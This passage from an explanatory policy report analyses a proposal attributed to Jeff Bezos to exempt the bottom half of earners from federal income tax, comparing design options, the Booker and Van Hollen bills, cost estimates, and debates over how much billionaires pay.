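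Spending fell most at the Department of Education, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects bank deposits, and the Small Business Administration. Every other decrease was smaller than the Small Business Administration's $32 billion. The Congressional Budget Office attributes these three decreases to the student loan changes and revised loan estimates, the end of a surge in spending on bank failures, lower spending from an education fund, and a large disaster-loan cost in 2024 that did not recur. It mentions no dismissals or cancelled contracts.

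This is weak evidence about DOGE. It began almost four months into fiscal 2025, many small cuts could add up to a large one, and spending might have risen faster without them. But spending rose again in fiscal 2026, by $386 billion according to BNN Bloomberg. Growth elsewhere exceeded whatever DOGE saved, leaving nothing for a tax cut. Much of that growth was in areas where looking for waste helps least. The Congressional Budget Office attributes the 2025 increase in Social Security spending mostly to higher average benefits and more recipients, and the increase in interest spending mostly to a larger debt.

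### Is it a small sum?

On the narrow definition, Bezos is right that the sum is small. The government spent about $20 billion a day in fiscal 2026, so the exemption would cost four or five days' spending. *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026), from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that argues for smaller deficits, puts the year's interest bill at $1.1 trillion. That is $125 billion more than the year before, an increase larger than the cost of the exemption. The government also had to refund $145 billion in tariffs that year after losing a Supreme Court case. Bezos only needs to show that one dollar in eighty of federal spending could be better spent, not that the budget is full of waste.

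Bezos could even concede that nobody will find the money to replace the lost revenue. If the government borrowed the full cost, the exemption would add about $900 billion to the debt over ten years, before interest and without allowing for growth in incomes. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget puts the debt held by the public at $32.3 trillion and cites a projection of $56.2 trillion by 2036. The exemption would make that increase about 4% larger.

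But this defence works equally well for almost any tax cut or spending programme of the same size, and Congress could pass ten of them on the same grounds. For the same $90 billion, it could increase the child tax credit and help many parents whom the exemption would miss.

The sum also stays small only if Congress keeps to the bottom half by AGI, which would leave out Bezos's nurse.

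## "Zero": how the exemption could be written into law

Congress could write Bezos's exemption into law in three obvious ways. It could exempt everyone below an income limit and leave everyone else's taxes unchanged, withdraw the exemption gradually above the limit, or raise the standard deduction so that nobody pays tax on income below it. The choice matters most to people just above the limit, and it could raise the annual cost from about $90 billion to more than $400 billion.

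Whichever it chose, Congress would have to put a dollar amount in the law. The IRS can't identify the middle return until everyone has filed, which is why the newest figure, $53,801, is for 2023. The examples below use $53,801 as the limit and the 2026 brackets the IRS (2025) announced. They are for the single, childless Amazon worker on $52,000, who owes $4,060.

Suppose Amazon offers this worker a promotion that pays $60,000. Under current law, the tax would rise to $5,020, so the worker would keep $7,040 of the $8,000 raise after federal income tax.

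### A strict cutoff

The most literal version of Bezos's idea would cancel the tax on every return with an AGI below $53,801 and change nothing else. The Amazon worker would save the full $4,060. But a single person with an AGI of exactly $53,801 would owe $4,276, which is 10% of the first $12,400 of taxable income plus 12% of the other $25,301. Earning one dollar more than $53,800 would therefore cost that person $4,276, an effect called an income cliff.

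The Amazon worker could easily go over the limit. Working 53 hours of overtime across the year, at time and a half, would bring in about $1,830 and put the worker just past it. After income tax and payroll tax, the worker would be about $2,600 worse off than without the overtime. The worker would still gain from the promotion, but would keep only $2,980 of the $8,000 raise after income tax. Anyone earning between $53,801 and about $58,660 would have less after income tax than someone earning $53,800.

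People would have good reason to stay out of that range, and some could do so without earning less. Someone earning $58,000 who paid $4,200 into a traditional workplace retirement plan would get under the limit and save $4,780 in tax. Their take-home pay would rise by $580, and they would still have the $4,200 in the account. A self-employed plumber could send December's invoices in January to move that income into the next tax year.

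The cutoff is the cheapest of the three designs because nobody above the limit is supposed to gain. It would still cost more than the bottom half now pays, since some people from the top half would move below the limit and stop paying. The loss from reaching the limit would vary by family. A childless couple with a joint AGI of $53,801 would lose $2,160, while a single parent of two young children would lose nothing, because credits already cancel that parent's tax.

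### A gradual phase-out

Congress often avoids cliffs by withdrawing a benefit gradually. For example, the Lifetime Learning Credit for tuition shrinks to nothing as a single filer's income rises from $80,000 to $90,000. Congress could likewise phase out the exemption over the first $20,000 of income above the limit.

At $73,801, where the phase-out would end, a single filer owes $7,406. The tax would have to climb from zero to that amount over $20,000 of income:

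$7,406 ÷ $20,000 ≈ 37%

So the filer would lose about 37 cents of each extra dollar to federal income tax, compared with 12 or 22 cents now. The top federal rate is also 37%, but single people pay it only on taxable income above $640,600. With payroll tax and New York's state and city taxes, the marginal rate in Queens would be about 54%. The promoted Amazon worker would owe about $2,300 and keep about $5,700 of the raise, much more than under the strict cutoff but less than today.

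The rate could vary across the phase-out. If Congress gave a credit of $4,276 and reduced it evenly, the filer would lose 33 cents of each additional dollar earned up to $66,500 and 43 cents after that. A longer phase-out would lower the rate but extend to higher incomes. If it were spread over $50,000 of income, the filer would lose 28 cents per dollar, and the phase-out would end at $103,801, well into the top half of earners.

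The nurse on $75,000 earns $1,199 too much to benefit from the version with a $20,000 phase-out. Congress could start the phase-out at her salary, but a higher starting point means more tax to restore over the same range. A single filer owes $12,070 on $95,000, so the tax would have to rise by 60 cents for each extra dollar earned between $75,000 and $95,000.

The additional cost comes from people in the phase-out range, who would all get a partial tax cut. A childless single filer there would save about $1,900 on average. If a tenth of all returns, about 15 million, fall in the range, the government would lose up to $29 billion a year on top of the $90 billion lost by exempting the bottom half. The additional loss might be smaller because couples and parents already owe less.

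The effect on work is hard to predict from the 37% alone. People in the range would have less reason to earn more, but people below the limit would have more reason to, because they would pay only payroll and state taxes on each extra dollar.

### A larger standard deduction

Congress could avoid the cliff and the high marginal rate by raising the standard deduction for single filers from $16,100 to $53,801. The Amazon worker would owe nothing at $52,000 and $620 after the promotion. The nurse would pay $2,296 instead of $7,670, and her marginal rate would fall from 22% to 12%.

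But everyone with a higher income would get the deduction too, and it is worth more to people in higher brackets. Someone whose top rate is 37% would save 37% of the $37,701 increase, or $13,949, over three times as much as a worker at the limit would save.

| Single filer's wages | Tax now | Saving with a strict cutoff | Saving with a $20,000 phase-out | Saving with a larger deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
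| $52,000 | $4,060 | $4,060 | $4,060 | $4,060 |
| $60,000 | $5,020 | $0 | $2,724 | $4,400 |
| $75,000 | $7,670 | $0 | $0 | $5,374 |
| $150,000 | $24,734 | $0 | $0 | $8,858 |
| $2,000,000 | about $690,000 | $0 | $0 | $13,949 |

A single filer could save at most $13,949. Many rich people would save less because they itemise, which means they subtract their actual mortgage interest, charitable gifts and certain other expenses instead of the standard deduction. Someone who already itemises $40,000 would gain only from the part of the new deduction above $40,000.

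The cost is far larger than the 3% because most of the relief goes to people Bezos did not propose to exempt. If the 76.5 million returns in the top half saved $5,000 each on average, the government would lose over $380 billion a year on them alone, about four times what the bottom half now pays.

Congress could take some of this back by raising rates on higher incomes. Bezos wanted to debate taxes on the rich separately, but that would be hard with this design.

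### Booker's bill

Two Democratic senators introduced bills along these lines in March 2026, about ten weeks before Bezos spoke. Cory Booker's Keep Your Pay Act would raise the standard deduction to $37,500 for single filers, $56,250 for heads of household and $75,000 for couples filing jointly. The bill would also enlarge the child tax credit, pay it in full to parents who owe no tax, and increase the earned income credit for workers without children.

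Under this bill, the Amazon worker would still owe $1,492 and the nurse $4,252. The nurse's salary matches the $75,000 in Booker's slogan, but she would owe nothing only if she were married and her husband had no income. The couple earning $30,000 each, who fall just outside the bottom half of returns, would owe nothing.

Sen. Cory Booker's office promised that the plan would be "fully paid for" by closing loopholes and raising taxes on the wealthy and big corporations. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to amend the Internal Revenue Code of 1986*, a section-by-section summary, the bill would raise the top two income tax rates from 35% and 37% to 41% and 43%. The higher rates and the larger deduction would both end after 2035. Booker has also talked about raising the corporate tax and the tax on share buybacks, but hasn't given rates.

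The larger deduction is expensive even though it stops well short of $53,801 for a single filer. Novak (2026), in *Deductions vs. Rate Caps*, an analysis for the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that it would cost $5.1 trillion over ten years, including $431 billion in 2027, the first full year. By Novak's estimates, the deduction alone would save the poorest fifth of households nothing on average, the next fifth $445, the middle fifth $2,065, and households between the 80th and 90th percentiles $7,165. On those averages, roughly four-fifths of the money would go to the top two-fifths of households and about 3% to the bottom two-fifths.

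The change would also affect charities and homeowners. Novak estimated that the share of filers who itemise would fall from 13.3% to 2.3%, so about 18.5 million filers would lose the tax incentive to give to charity or take out a mortgage. Some economists might welcome this as a simplification. A deduction of $53,801 for single filers would presumably leave even fewer of them itemising.

### Van Hollen's bill

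Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland chose a cap on tax. His bill, U.S. Congress' *Working Americans' Tax Cut Act* (2026), would limit a single person's income tax to 25.5% of income above $46,000. Single people with incomes of $80,500 or more would pay the ordinary tax. Both thresholds double for couples.

The Amazon worker, for example, is $6,000 over the exemption. The tax would be capped at 25.5% of that, or $1,530, which is $2,530 less than the ordinary tax. The nurse is $29,000 over, so her tax would be capped at $7,395, saving her only $275.

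Van Hollen's plan also phases out the saving. The exemption ends at $46,000, and the saving shrinks above that because the capped tax rises faster than the ordinary tax. The Amazon worker's marginal rate would rise from 12% to 25.5%, still much lower than the 37% in the $20,000 phase-out. The rate is lower because Van Hollen's plan starts withdrawing the saving at a lower income and spreads the withdrawal over $34,500.

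Novak criticised the sudden loss of eligibility at $80,500 as a cliff, but crossing that limit would cost a single filer only about $83. Wamhoff (2026), in *Analysis of Sen. Chris Van Hollen's Approach to Tax Policy*, explained that the bill needs no separate phase-out because the ordinary tax is nearly as low as the capped tax by that point, and the two would be equal at about $82,900. Wamhoff works for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), which favours more progressive taxes, but the arithmetic supports his explanation for people who take the standard deduction.

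The bill would also push some families' income tax below zero. Its cap applies before credits, so parents could receive more of the child tax credit in cash. *Working Americans' Tax Cut Act*, an explainer from Sen. Chris Van Hollen's office, gives the example of a family of four earning $95,000, who would save about $6,000. With two young children, that family now owes about $2,640, so most of the saving would come as a payment from the IRS. The Amazon worker with two young children would also get about $2,000 more in cash each year.

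Van Hollen based the $46,000 on an estimate of what a single adult needs to cover basic living costs, and the amount would rise each year with consumer prices. If wages grew faster than prices, fewer people would qualify over time, whereas an exemption for the lower-earning half would still cover half of earners, however well off they became.

The bill would pay for the cap with a surtax on high incomes. Single filers would pay an extra 5% on income between $1 million and $2 million, 10% between $2 million and $5 million, and 12% above $5 million. The thresholds for couples would be 50% higher.

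| Single filer's wages | Tax now | Change under Booker's bill | Change under Van Hollen's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $1,420 | −$1,420 | −$1,420 |
| $46,000 | $3,340 | −$2,490 | −$3,340 |
| $52,000 | $4,060 | −$2,568 | −$2,530 |
| $75,000 | $7,670 | −$3,418 | −$275 |
| $150,000 | $24,734 | −$5,136 | $0 |
| $2,000,000 | about $690,000 | +$94,459 | +$50,000 |

### What the bills would cost, and who would gain

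Several research groups have estimated the cost of each bill over the ten years to 2035. Penn Wharton's estimates are in *The Keep Your Pay Act* and *Working Americans' Tax Cut Act* (both Novak, 2026). The Tax Foundation's are in *Details and Analysis of the Van Hollen and Booker Tax Cut Plans* (Watson and York). CBS News reported the Yale Budget Lab's estimates in *2 bills would erase income taxes for many Americans*.

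| Effect on federal revenue, 2026–2035 | Booker | Van Hollen |
|---|---|---|
| Tax cuts and credits (Penn Wharton) | −$6.4 trillion | −$1.4 trillion |
| Higher taxes on top incomes (Penn Wharton) | +$1.4 trillion | +$1.6 trillion |
| Net effect (Penn Wharton) | −$5.0 trillion | +$0.26 trillion |
| Net effect (Tax Foundation) | −$6.7 trillion | −$0.09 trillion |
| Net effect (Yale Budget Lab) | −$5.3 trillion | about zero |

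All three found that Booker's bill would leave a gap of at least $5 trillion, or about $500 billion a year. Booker also plans business taxes that would reduce the gap, but he hasn't specified them. To close it, they would have to raise nearly a fifth as much as the individual income tax does now.

The estimates for Van Hollen's bill are much closer to zero. They differ on whether it would gain or lose money, partly because Novak assumed the surtax thresholds would stay fixed, so inflation would push more people over them each year. The bill actually raises the thresholds with consumer prices. Penn Wharton's estimate of the surtax revenue is therefore probably too high, and the bill would come closer to breaking even than to raising $264 billion.

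Even so, Van Hollen's tax cut alone would cost considerably more over ten years than the roughly $900 billion for Bezos's exemption, despite its lower limit for single people. The extra money would go mainly to couples with incomes up to $92,000 and to people in the range where the benefit shrinks, many of whom are in the top half. This is perhaps the best evidence of how the cost can grow beyond the 3% of federal income tax that the lower half pays when a senator tries to turn a similar idea into a workable law.

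Watson and York also estimated the average gain or loss for each income group in 2027:

| Income group | Booker | Van Hollen |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | +$1,257 | +$12 |
| Second fifth | +$1,833 | +$504 |
| Middle fifth | +$3,398 | +$2,273 |
| Fourth fifth | +$5,312 | +$777 |
| Richest fifth | +$2,659 | −$4,109 |
| Richest 0.1% | −$196,183 | −$688,773 |

The poorest fifth would gain from Booker's bill because of its refundable credits. Van Hollen's bill has no such credits, and most people in that group already owe no income tax. Chuck Marr of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group focused on low-income Americans, told CBS News that both bills were "poorly targeted" and that credits often do more for low-income families. His objection applies at least as strongly to Bezos's idea, which also has no credits.

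Using the Tax Foundation's model, Watson and York estimated that Van Hollen's cap, which creates a zero rate followed by a higher one, would increase work by the equivalent of 188,000 full-time jobs. In their estimate, the stronger incentive to work below $46,000 would outweigh the weaker one that some people would face above it. They expected the surtax to remove 321,000 jobs, leaving a net loss of 133,000. These numbers are small for an economy of this size, and they depend on the model's assumptions about how strongly people react to tax. The estimate for the cap suggests that a well-designed phase-out need not discourage work overall, though Bezos's higher limit would make one harder to design.

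Critics on the right and left object to both the principle and the details. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation argues in *Analysis of 2026 Tax Proposals* (2026) that the bills would narrow the tax base (the total income the government can tax) and add to the deficit. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes, estimated in *The False Premise Behind New Democratic Tax Proposals* that Van Hollen's bill would raise the number of filers who owe nothing from 37 million to about 66 million.

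Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, told The American Prospect (2026) that a sweeping middle-class tax cut was not "the right approach", because people are mainly frustrated with how the economy works. City Journal's *Democrats Join the Tax-Cut Race* repeats a related argument, that taxing the rich can raise only so much revenue and Democrats might rather spend it on poverty relief and health care.

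Supporters such as Patriotic Millionaires, a group of wealthy people who want higher taxes on the rich, answer the worry about special treatment by arguing that general relief on the income people need to live on would reduce the pressure for narrower tax breaks. The 2025 budget law created several of these, including breaks for tips and overtime, which don't help a worker who earns the same income from an ordinary salary.

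### The proposal since May 2026

Bezos's own proposal is still only an idea. According to a photo caption in Fore's article, dated 22 August, he planned to pitch it to President Trump. By early December there was no public report that he had done so, no known response from the White House, and no known bill in Congress that cited him.

In an interview that VladTV's *Andrew Yang* promoted on 5 June, Yang, who ran for president in 2020 on a promise of a universal basic income, agreed with Bezos that the bottom half should pay no income tax. International Business Times' *Elissa Slotkin Says Every American Pays More In Taxes Than Jeff Bezos* (2026) reported on 1 December that Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, had cited Bezos's tax record in calling for billionaires and large companies to pay more.

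The two Democratic bills have more political support, but they went to committee in March with little chance of passing. Accounting Today's *Democrats introduce bill to eliminate or reduce income taxes* attributed this to Republican control of Congress and the White House. Van Hollen's bill had 18 Senate co-sponsors, including Booker, so supporters of one bill do not necessarily reject the other.

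Democrats won the midterm elections and will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so Booker and Van Hollen will have to reintroduce theirs. They should then find it easier to get hearings and perhaps a vote, but Trump can still veto a tax bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

Trump is not obviously hostile to the general aim. In 2025, CBS News noted, he floated using tariff revenue to reduce or even abolish the income tax. He would probably find a surtax on millionaires harder to accept. Bezos's version might appeal more to Republicans because it raises nobody's taxes. But Democrats who want the rich to pay for the relief would have less reason to vote for it, as would anyone worried about the deficit.

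The next presidential election may matter more than the next Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Democrats Embrace Broad Tax Cuts Plans Ahead of 2028* (2026) described large tax cuts as a "somewhat surprising" idea gaining ground among ambitious Democrats. Van Hollen told the Washington Examiner, in *Democrat Chris Van Hollen pushes back on left-wing criticism*, that he expected a fair tax code to be "a big issue in 2028", and he called his bill one piece of a wider effort.

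## "Fair share": whether the rich pay enough, and whether everyone should pay something

Bezos told Sorkin that the United States already has "the most progressive tax system in the world". He may be right about taxes on household income, at least among rich countries. But when all taxes are counted, the top 1%'s share of taxes is only slightly larger than its share of income, and economists disagree about whether billionaires pay a higher or lower rate than other people. Critics on both the left and the right also object to his exemption, arguing that everyone should pay something.

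### The most progressive tax system in the world?

As proof, Bezos gave the shares of tax that the top 1% and the bottom half pay. Both figures describe a single American tax, so they can't show how the United States compares with other countries. A group's share of a tax is also a poor measure of progressivity, because people with more income would pay a larger share even under a flat tax. A better measure is the group's share of the tax divided by its share of income. This ratio is 1 for everyone under a flat tax and above 1 for the rich under a progressive tax.

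For federal income tax, the ratio for the top 1% was 1.86 in 2023, according to NTUF. *Who Pays Taxes in America in 2024* (Wamhoff, 2024) makes similar estimates for nearly all federal, state and local taxes combined, which give a lower ratio of 1.19.

| Group and tax | Share of income | Share of tax | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, federal income tax (2023) | 20.6% | 38.4% | 1.86 |
| Bottom half, federal income tax (2023) | 12.3% | 3.3% | 0.27 |
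| Top 1%, all taxes (2024) | 20.1% | 23.9% | 1.19 |
| Bottom two-fifths, all taxes (2024) | 8.9% | 6.3% | 0.71 |

Payroll, sales and property taxes account for most of the difference. Poorer families spend nearly everything they earn, so sales tax takes a larger share of their income. Wamhoff estimates that state and local taxes take 13.5% of the income of the poorest fifth and 9.2% of the income of the top 1%. With federal taxes included, the poorest fifth pays 17.1%, the middle fifth 26.4% and the top 1% 34.8%. The whole system is therefore progressive, but much less so than federal income tax. Krugman noted that President Trump's tariffs fall most heavily on people with low incomes, so the system has probably become less progressive since 2024.

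The US Treasury's *Distribution of Tax Burden Current Law 2025* shows that people like the nurse pay a smaller share of their income in federal income tax than the richest do, but a larger share in payroll tax. Families in her tenth of the income ranking pay an average of 4.8% of their income in federal income tax and 8.2% in payroll tax, while the top 0.1% pay 24.1% and 1.2%.

The best support for Bezos's claim is a comparison he didn't mention, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Growing Unequal?* (2008) compared household taxes, counting income tax and employees' social security contributions, in 24 member countries. In the mid-2000s, the richest tenth of Americans received 33.5% of income before taxes and benefits and paid 45.1% of these taxes. The ratio of their tax share to their income share, 1.35, was the highest in the group. In Sweden, the richest tenth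 received about 27% of income and paid about 27% of the taxes, a ratio of 1.

This comparison is old and leaves out sales taxes. Including them might help Bezos's case, since European countries rely on them more than the United States does. American billionaires also seem to pay high rates by European standards. In *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025) estimate that roughly the 400 wealthiest Americans paid 30% of their income in total taxes in 2010–2017, compared with 26% for a similar group in France in 2016 and less than 20% in the Netherlands. Research on Sweden and Norway gives figures close to the Dutch one. But after the 2017 tax cuts, the American rate fell to 24% in 2018–2020, below the French rate.

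So Bezos's claim is better than the evidence he gave for it. But the American system doesn't necessarily do more for low earners, because a progressive tax can be too small to redistribute much. Suppose one worker earns $20,000 and another $100,000. If the government taxes only the higher earner, at 15%, and spends the money equally on both, they end up with $27,500 and $92,500. If it taxes both at 40% and spends the money the same way, they end up with $36,000 and $84,000. The flat tax leaves a smaller gap because it raises over three times as much.

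Nordic countries are closer to the second case. Danish taxes were 48% of GDP in 2012, compared with 25% in the United States, according to *Income Taxes, Gross Hourly Wages, and the Anatomy of Behavioral Responses* (2025).

Researchers can get different rates for the same group and the same taxes. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the top 1% pays about 30% of its income in federal taxes, while Wamhoff estimates 25.5%. His figure is lower because he counts companies' retained profits as shareholders' income, assigns more of the corporate tax to foreign investors, and includes income that people hide from the IRS. Without the first two choices, his figure rises to 26.7%, and without all three it rises to 31.2%.

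### Bezos's own tax rate

Bezos complained to Sorkin that people sometimes say he doesn't pay taxes. "I pay billions of dollars in taxes," he said. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman said in an X post quoted by ThePrint that the real scandal is that "Jeff Bezos pays $0".

Neither is quite right for the years for which Bezos's tax records are public. In 2021, the investigative news outlet ProPublica obtained IRS data on thousands of the richest Americans. Its report, *The Secret IRS Files*, found that Bezos paid $1.4 billion in personal federal taxes from 2006 to 2018, which is far more than nothing but less than "billions". He has sold Amazon shares since then and may well have paid more. At the 20% rate on capital gains (profits from selling assets), he would owe $1 billion for every $5 billion of gains.

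ProPublica's best-known figure is a "true tax rate" of 0.98% for 2014–2018. Bezos paid $973 million in those five years. He reported $4.22 billion of income, so by the usual method his rate was 23%. But his fortune grew by $99 billion, mostly because Amazon's shares rose, and ProPublica divided his tax by that growth instead:

$973 million ÷ $99.0 billion ≈ 0.98%

According to *How We Calculated the True Tax Rates of the Wealthiest*, ProPublica took its wealth figures from the list of billionaires that Forbes publishes each March, and treated each estimate as the person's wealth at the end of the previous year.

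Most of the $99 billion was unrealised gains, or increases in the value of assets that the owner hasn't sold. Federal income tax doesn't apply to these gains. Moylan and Wilford (2021), in *ProPublica's Bombshell Tax Report That Wasn't*, defended this rule and called ProPublica's calculation nonsensical. They argued that owners don't benefit directly from a gain until they sell, and that they will owe tax when they do. They also pointed out that homeowners don't pay income tax each year on the rising value of their houses.

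Their argument is weaker for someone who never sells. When an owner dies, the law treats the heirs as if they had bought the shares at that day's price, so nobody pays capital gains tax on the earlier growth. Owners can also benefit from their shares before selling them, by using them as security for loans.

But taxing unrealised gains poses a real problem, because the gains can disappear after the owner has paid tax on them. ProPublica itself asked whether an entrepreneur who pays a large tax after a good year deserves a rebate if the shares plummet the next.

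The "true tax rate" also works badly for ordinary people. ProPublica estimated that a typical household in its early forties gained $65,000 of wealth from 2014 to 2018 and paid almost $62,000 in federal taxes. By the same method, its rate would be about 95%, because the household spent most of its wages on living costs, which the calculation ignores. A fairer comparison for Bezos's 0.98% is the 14% of income that ProPublica estimated a typical working household paid in federal taxes. Counting Bezos's living costs would hardly change his rate, because even several billion dollars of spending is small next to his $99 billion gain in wealth.

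Bezos is an extreme case. The White House's *What Is the Average Federal Individual Income Tax Rate* (2021) estimated that the 400 wealthiest families paid 8.2% of their income, including unrealised gains, in federal income tax from 2010 to 2018. ProPublica's *You May Be Paying a Higher Tax Rate Than a Billionaire* found that the 25 richest Americans paid 15.8% of their reported income, well below the 26.3% average for the top 1%.

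### Do billionaires pay a lower rate than everyone else?

Income tax figures leave out much of the tax the very rich pay. Balkir and colleagues therefore also counted corporate, state, local and estate taxes, and treated each billionaire's share of company profits as income, whether or not the company paid it out. They concluded that in 2018–2020 the wealthiest 400 or so Americans paid 24% of their income in tax, compared with 30% for the whole population. About 9 of the 24 percentage points were corporate tax.

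The economist David Splinter reached the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, summarised his corrections:

| | Wealthiest 400 or so | Whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Balkir and colleagues | 24% | 30% |
| Splinter | 38% | 25% |

Splinter's largest correction, worth 8 points, is for fortunes that Forbes lists under one name but that belong to several relatives who file their own tax returns. Dividing a family's income among too few people makes each one look richer and more lightly taxed. He added 3 points for double-counted gains and another 3 for missing state and local taxes. He also lowered the rate for the whole population by counting government benefits as income and subtracting refundable credits from taxes.

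Even if the correction for families is right for the group as a whole, it may change little for Bezos, whose wealth comes mainly from his own Amazon shares. Cato also objected that Balkir and colleagues assign all corporate tax to shareholders, when workers may bear part of it through lower wages. Assigning some of that tax to workers would, by itself, lower the billionaires' rate. Cato gets a higher rate only by also removing the undistributed company profits from their income.

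Cato also reports rates as high as 73% if charitable gifts count as tax. Gifts may do as much good as taxes, or more, but donors decide where they go, so they do little to settle how much the rich should contribute to what voters have chosen to fund.

By both sides' estimates, a surgeon or banker with a very large salary pays a higher tax rate than the typical billionaire. Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025) reproduces Splinter's summary, in which total rates rise from 2% for the poorest fifth to 45% for the top 0.01% by income. Splinter puts the rate for the wealthiest 400 at 38%. Balkir and colleagues also found a rate of 45% for people with the highest earnings from work.

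An editorial in the *Washington Post*, which Bezos owns, made the same argument about tax shares a few weeks before he did. Vela (2026), in *The Washington Post Is Wrong*, replied for ITEP that the editorial ignored other taxes and unrealised gains. One of the newspaper's examples suggests that income tax stops being progressive near the top. Filers reporting $10 million or more received 5.9% of income and paid 10.9% of income tax. Their share of the tax was therefore 1.85 times their share of income, almost the same ratio as for the top 1% as a whole.

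Averages also hide large differences within the top 1%, where effective tax rates range from 3% to 45%, according to a Yale Budget Lab finding cited by InvestmentNews. Someone who wants the rich to pay a "fair share" could therefore be asking to raise rates for the whole group or to bring those who now pay very little up to the rate others in it pay.

### A billionaire in the bottom half

Bezos owed no federal income tax in 2007 or 2011. In 2011 he was worth about $18 billion, but he reported a loss because his investment losses exceeded his income. ProPublica found that he also received a $4,000 tax credit for his children. The exemption he proposes for struggling workers, with an income limit of $53,801, would have covered him that year.

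He would have gained nothing, since he already owed nothing. A billionaire who reported $50,000 of taxable interest would gain at most $4,276, the tax a single person owes at the limit. Even if every American billionaire qualified, the cost would be trivial. The bigger problems are fairness and how the policy would look when a newspaper found the first such case.

Someone can owe no federal income tax in a given year and still have a high AGI. In 2016 and 2017, the investor Carl Icahn reported a total AGI of $544 million but paid no federal income tax, because he deducted the interest on his loans. An AGI limit would put him in the top half. It is less clear where Bezos would have fallen in 2007, when he offset all $46 million of his reported income with losses and deductions, some of which may have been subtracted after AGI was calculated.

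Congress could keep very rich people out by adding a limit on investment income, as it already does for the earned income credit. This would also exclude the retiree with $1.25 million in savings, but it would make the form longer and create a second income cliff.

### Borrowing against shares

Sorkin asked Bezos about "buy, borrow, die", a phrase that the law professor Edward McCaffery coined for a way of spending a fortune without paying tax on it. It works like this:

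1. A founder owns shares that cost almost nothing and are now worth billions. The founder owes no tax on the increase because they haven't sold.
2. The founder borrows from a bank and pledges some of the shares as security. The loan isn't income, because the founder has to repay it.
3. The founder lives on the borrowed money and pays the interest, perhaps by borrowing more.
4. When the founder dies, the gain disappears for tax purposes. The heirs can sell shares to repay the loan without owing capital gains tax on the growth during the founder's life.

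The Supreme Court ruled in 1920 that a gain becomes income only when the owner receives something from it. According to ProPublica, Cordell Hull, the congressman known as the father of the income tax, warned that industrialists would borrow against their shares and never pay income tax.

But borrowing is not free. Suppose a founder wants $100 million to spend. The founder would have to sell $125 million of shares, because 20% would go in tax. Borrowing would let the founder keep those shares, but at 5% interest, added to the loan each year, the debt would grow to $163 million in ten years. The table shows what the heirs would have left from the $125 million of shares, before any estate tax, if the founder died then.

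| Yearly growth of the shares | Value after ten years | Left after repaying the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $246 million | $83 million |
| 5% | $204 million | $41 million |
| 3% | $168 million | $5 million |
| 1% | $138 million | −$25 million |

If the shares grow as fast as the debt, the heirs are $41 million better off than if the founder had sold, which is the $25 million of avoided tax plus ten years of growth on it. If the shares do badly, the founder would have done better to sell and pay the tax. A sharp fall in their price could also lead the bank to demand repayment.

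The 40% estate tax should in theory catch what capital gains tax misses. But Balkir and colleagues found that, among people in the top 400 who died, it took only 7% of the wealth of those who were single and 0.8% of the wealth of those who were married.

Bezos told Sorkin that, as far as he knew, there was "no truth" to the practice. He said he routinely sells Amazon shares to fund Blue Origin and other companies, and pays tax each time. His reported income of $4.22 billion over five years supports this account of his own finances, but his denial is wrong about other people. ProPublica found that Larry Ellison of Oracle had a credit line secured by about $10 billion of shares in 2014. Musk had pledged Tesla shares worth $57.7 billion as security for personal loans. When Sorkin mentioned Musk, Bezos said if there was a true loophole, it should be fixed.

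It is less clear how common the practice is. Banks don't generally report such loans to the IRS, so most of these loans don't appear in ProPublica's records. *The Role of Unrealized Gains and Borrowing in the Taxation of the Rich*, by the law professors Edward Fox and Zachary Liscow, uses a Federal Reserve survey and finds that rich people borrow little compared with their untaxed gains and mostly hold their assets. The survey leaves out the Forbes 400, so it can't rule out heavy borrowing by people like Musk and Ellison.

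Still, holding assets plausibly matters more than borrowing against them. Few billionaires can spend more than a small part of their fortune, and they have no reason to borrow money they don't need to spend. A tax on loans would therefore miss most untaxed gains. Ending the rule that erases taxable gains at death would reach more of them.

### "You could double the taxes I pay"

Bezos told Sorkin that doubling his taxes would not help a teacher in Queens. He paid an average of about $195 million a year in taxes from 2014 to 2018. Doubling that would raise enough to cover the federal income tax of about 25,000 nurses earning $75,000 each. If he now pays $2 billion a year, doubling it would cover about 260,000 nurses.

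That would help those nurses, but exempting the whole bottom half would now cost about $90 billion a year, and even $2 billion is only about 2% of that. Bezos is right that his taxes alone can't solve the problem, but nobody is proposing to tax only him. In 2023, the top 1% paid about $823 billion in federal income tax. Replacing the $70 billion that the bottom half paid that year would have increased the top 1%'s tax bill by about 8.5% and raised its average rate from 26.3% to 28.5%.

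Mamdani's reply, that a few teachers in Queens "would beg to differ", is more convincing for the taxes he wants than for federal tax. A teacher's pay comes mainly from the city and the state, so extra federal tax from Bezos would reach a Queens school only if Congress sent it there. But ThePrint noted that Mamdani wants higher taxes on rich people and luxury property to pay for city services. That money would go into the same budget as teachers' salaries.

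Bezos supports one such tax. Sorkin asked him about a pied-à-terre tax, a charge on second homes in New York City, and mentioned that Bezos has a home there. Bezos objected to a video Mamdani had made outside the investor Ken Griffin's home, but called the tax itself "a fine thing for New York to do", according to CNBC's transcript. That view is inconsistent with believing that taxing people like him never helps New Yorkers, unless he thinks the city will waste all the proceeds.

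Bezos seems to worry mainly about how governments spend tax money. He said New York spends 30% more on each student than Chicago, Los Angeles or Boston, which would be about $10,000 more a year, and that administrators absorb the money before it reaches teachers. If so, raising more revenue would do little for teachers until the city changed how it spends. But how much a tax raises and how well a government spends the money are separate questions. Waste is a reason to manage spending better or to lower taxes in general, but not to cut the nurse's taxes and leave a billionaire's alone.

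The objection also doesn't apply if the money pays for the exemption Bezos proposes. Congress could raise the top rates and cancel the nurse's tax. Her employer would then simply withhold less from each paycheck, without the money passing through a school administrator.

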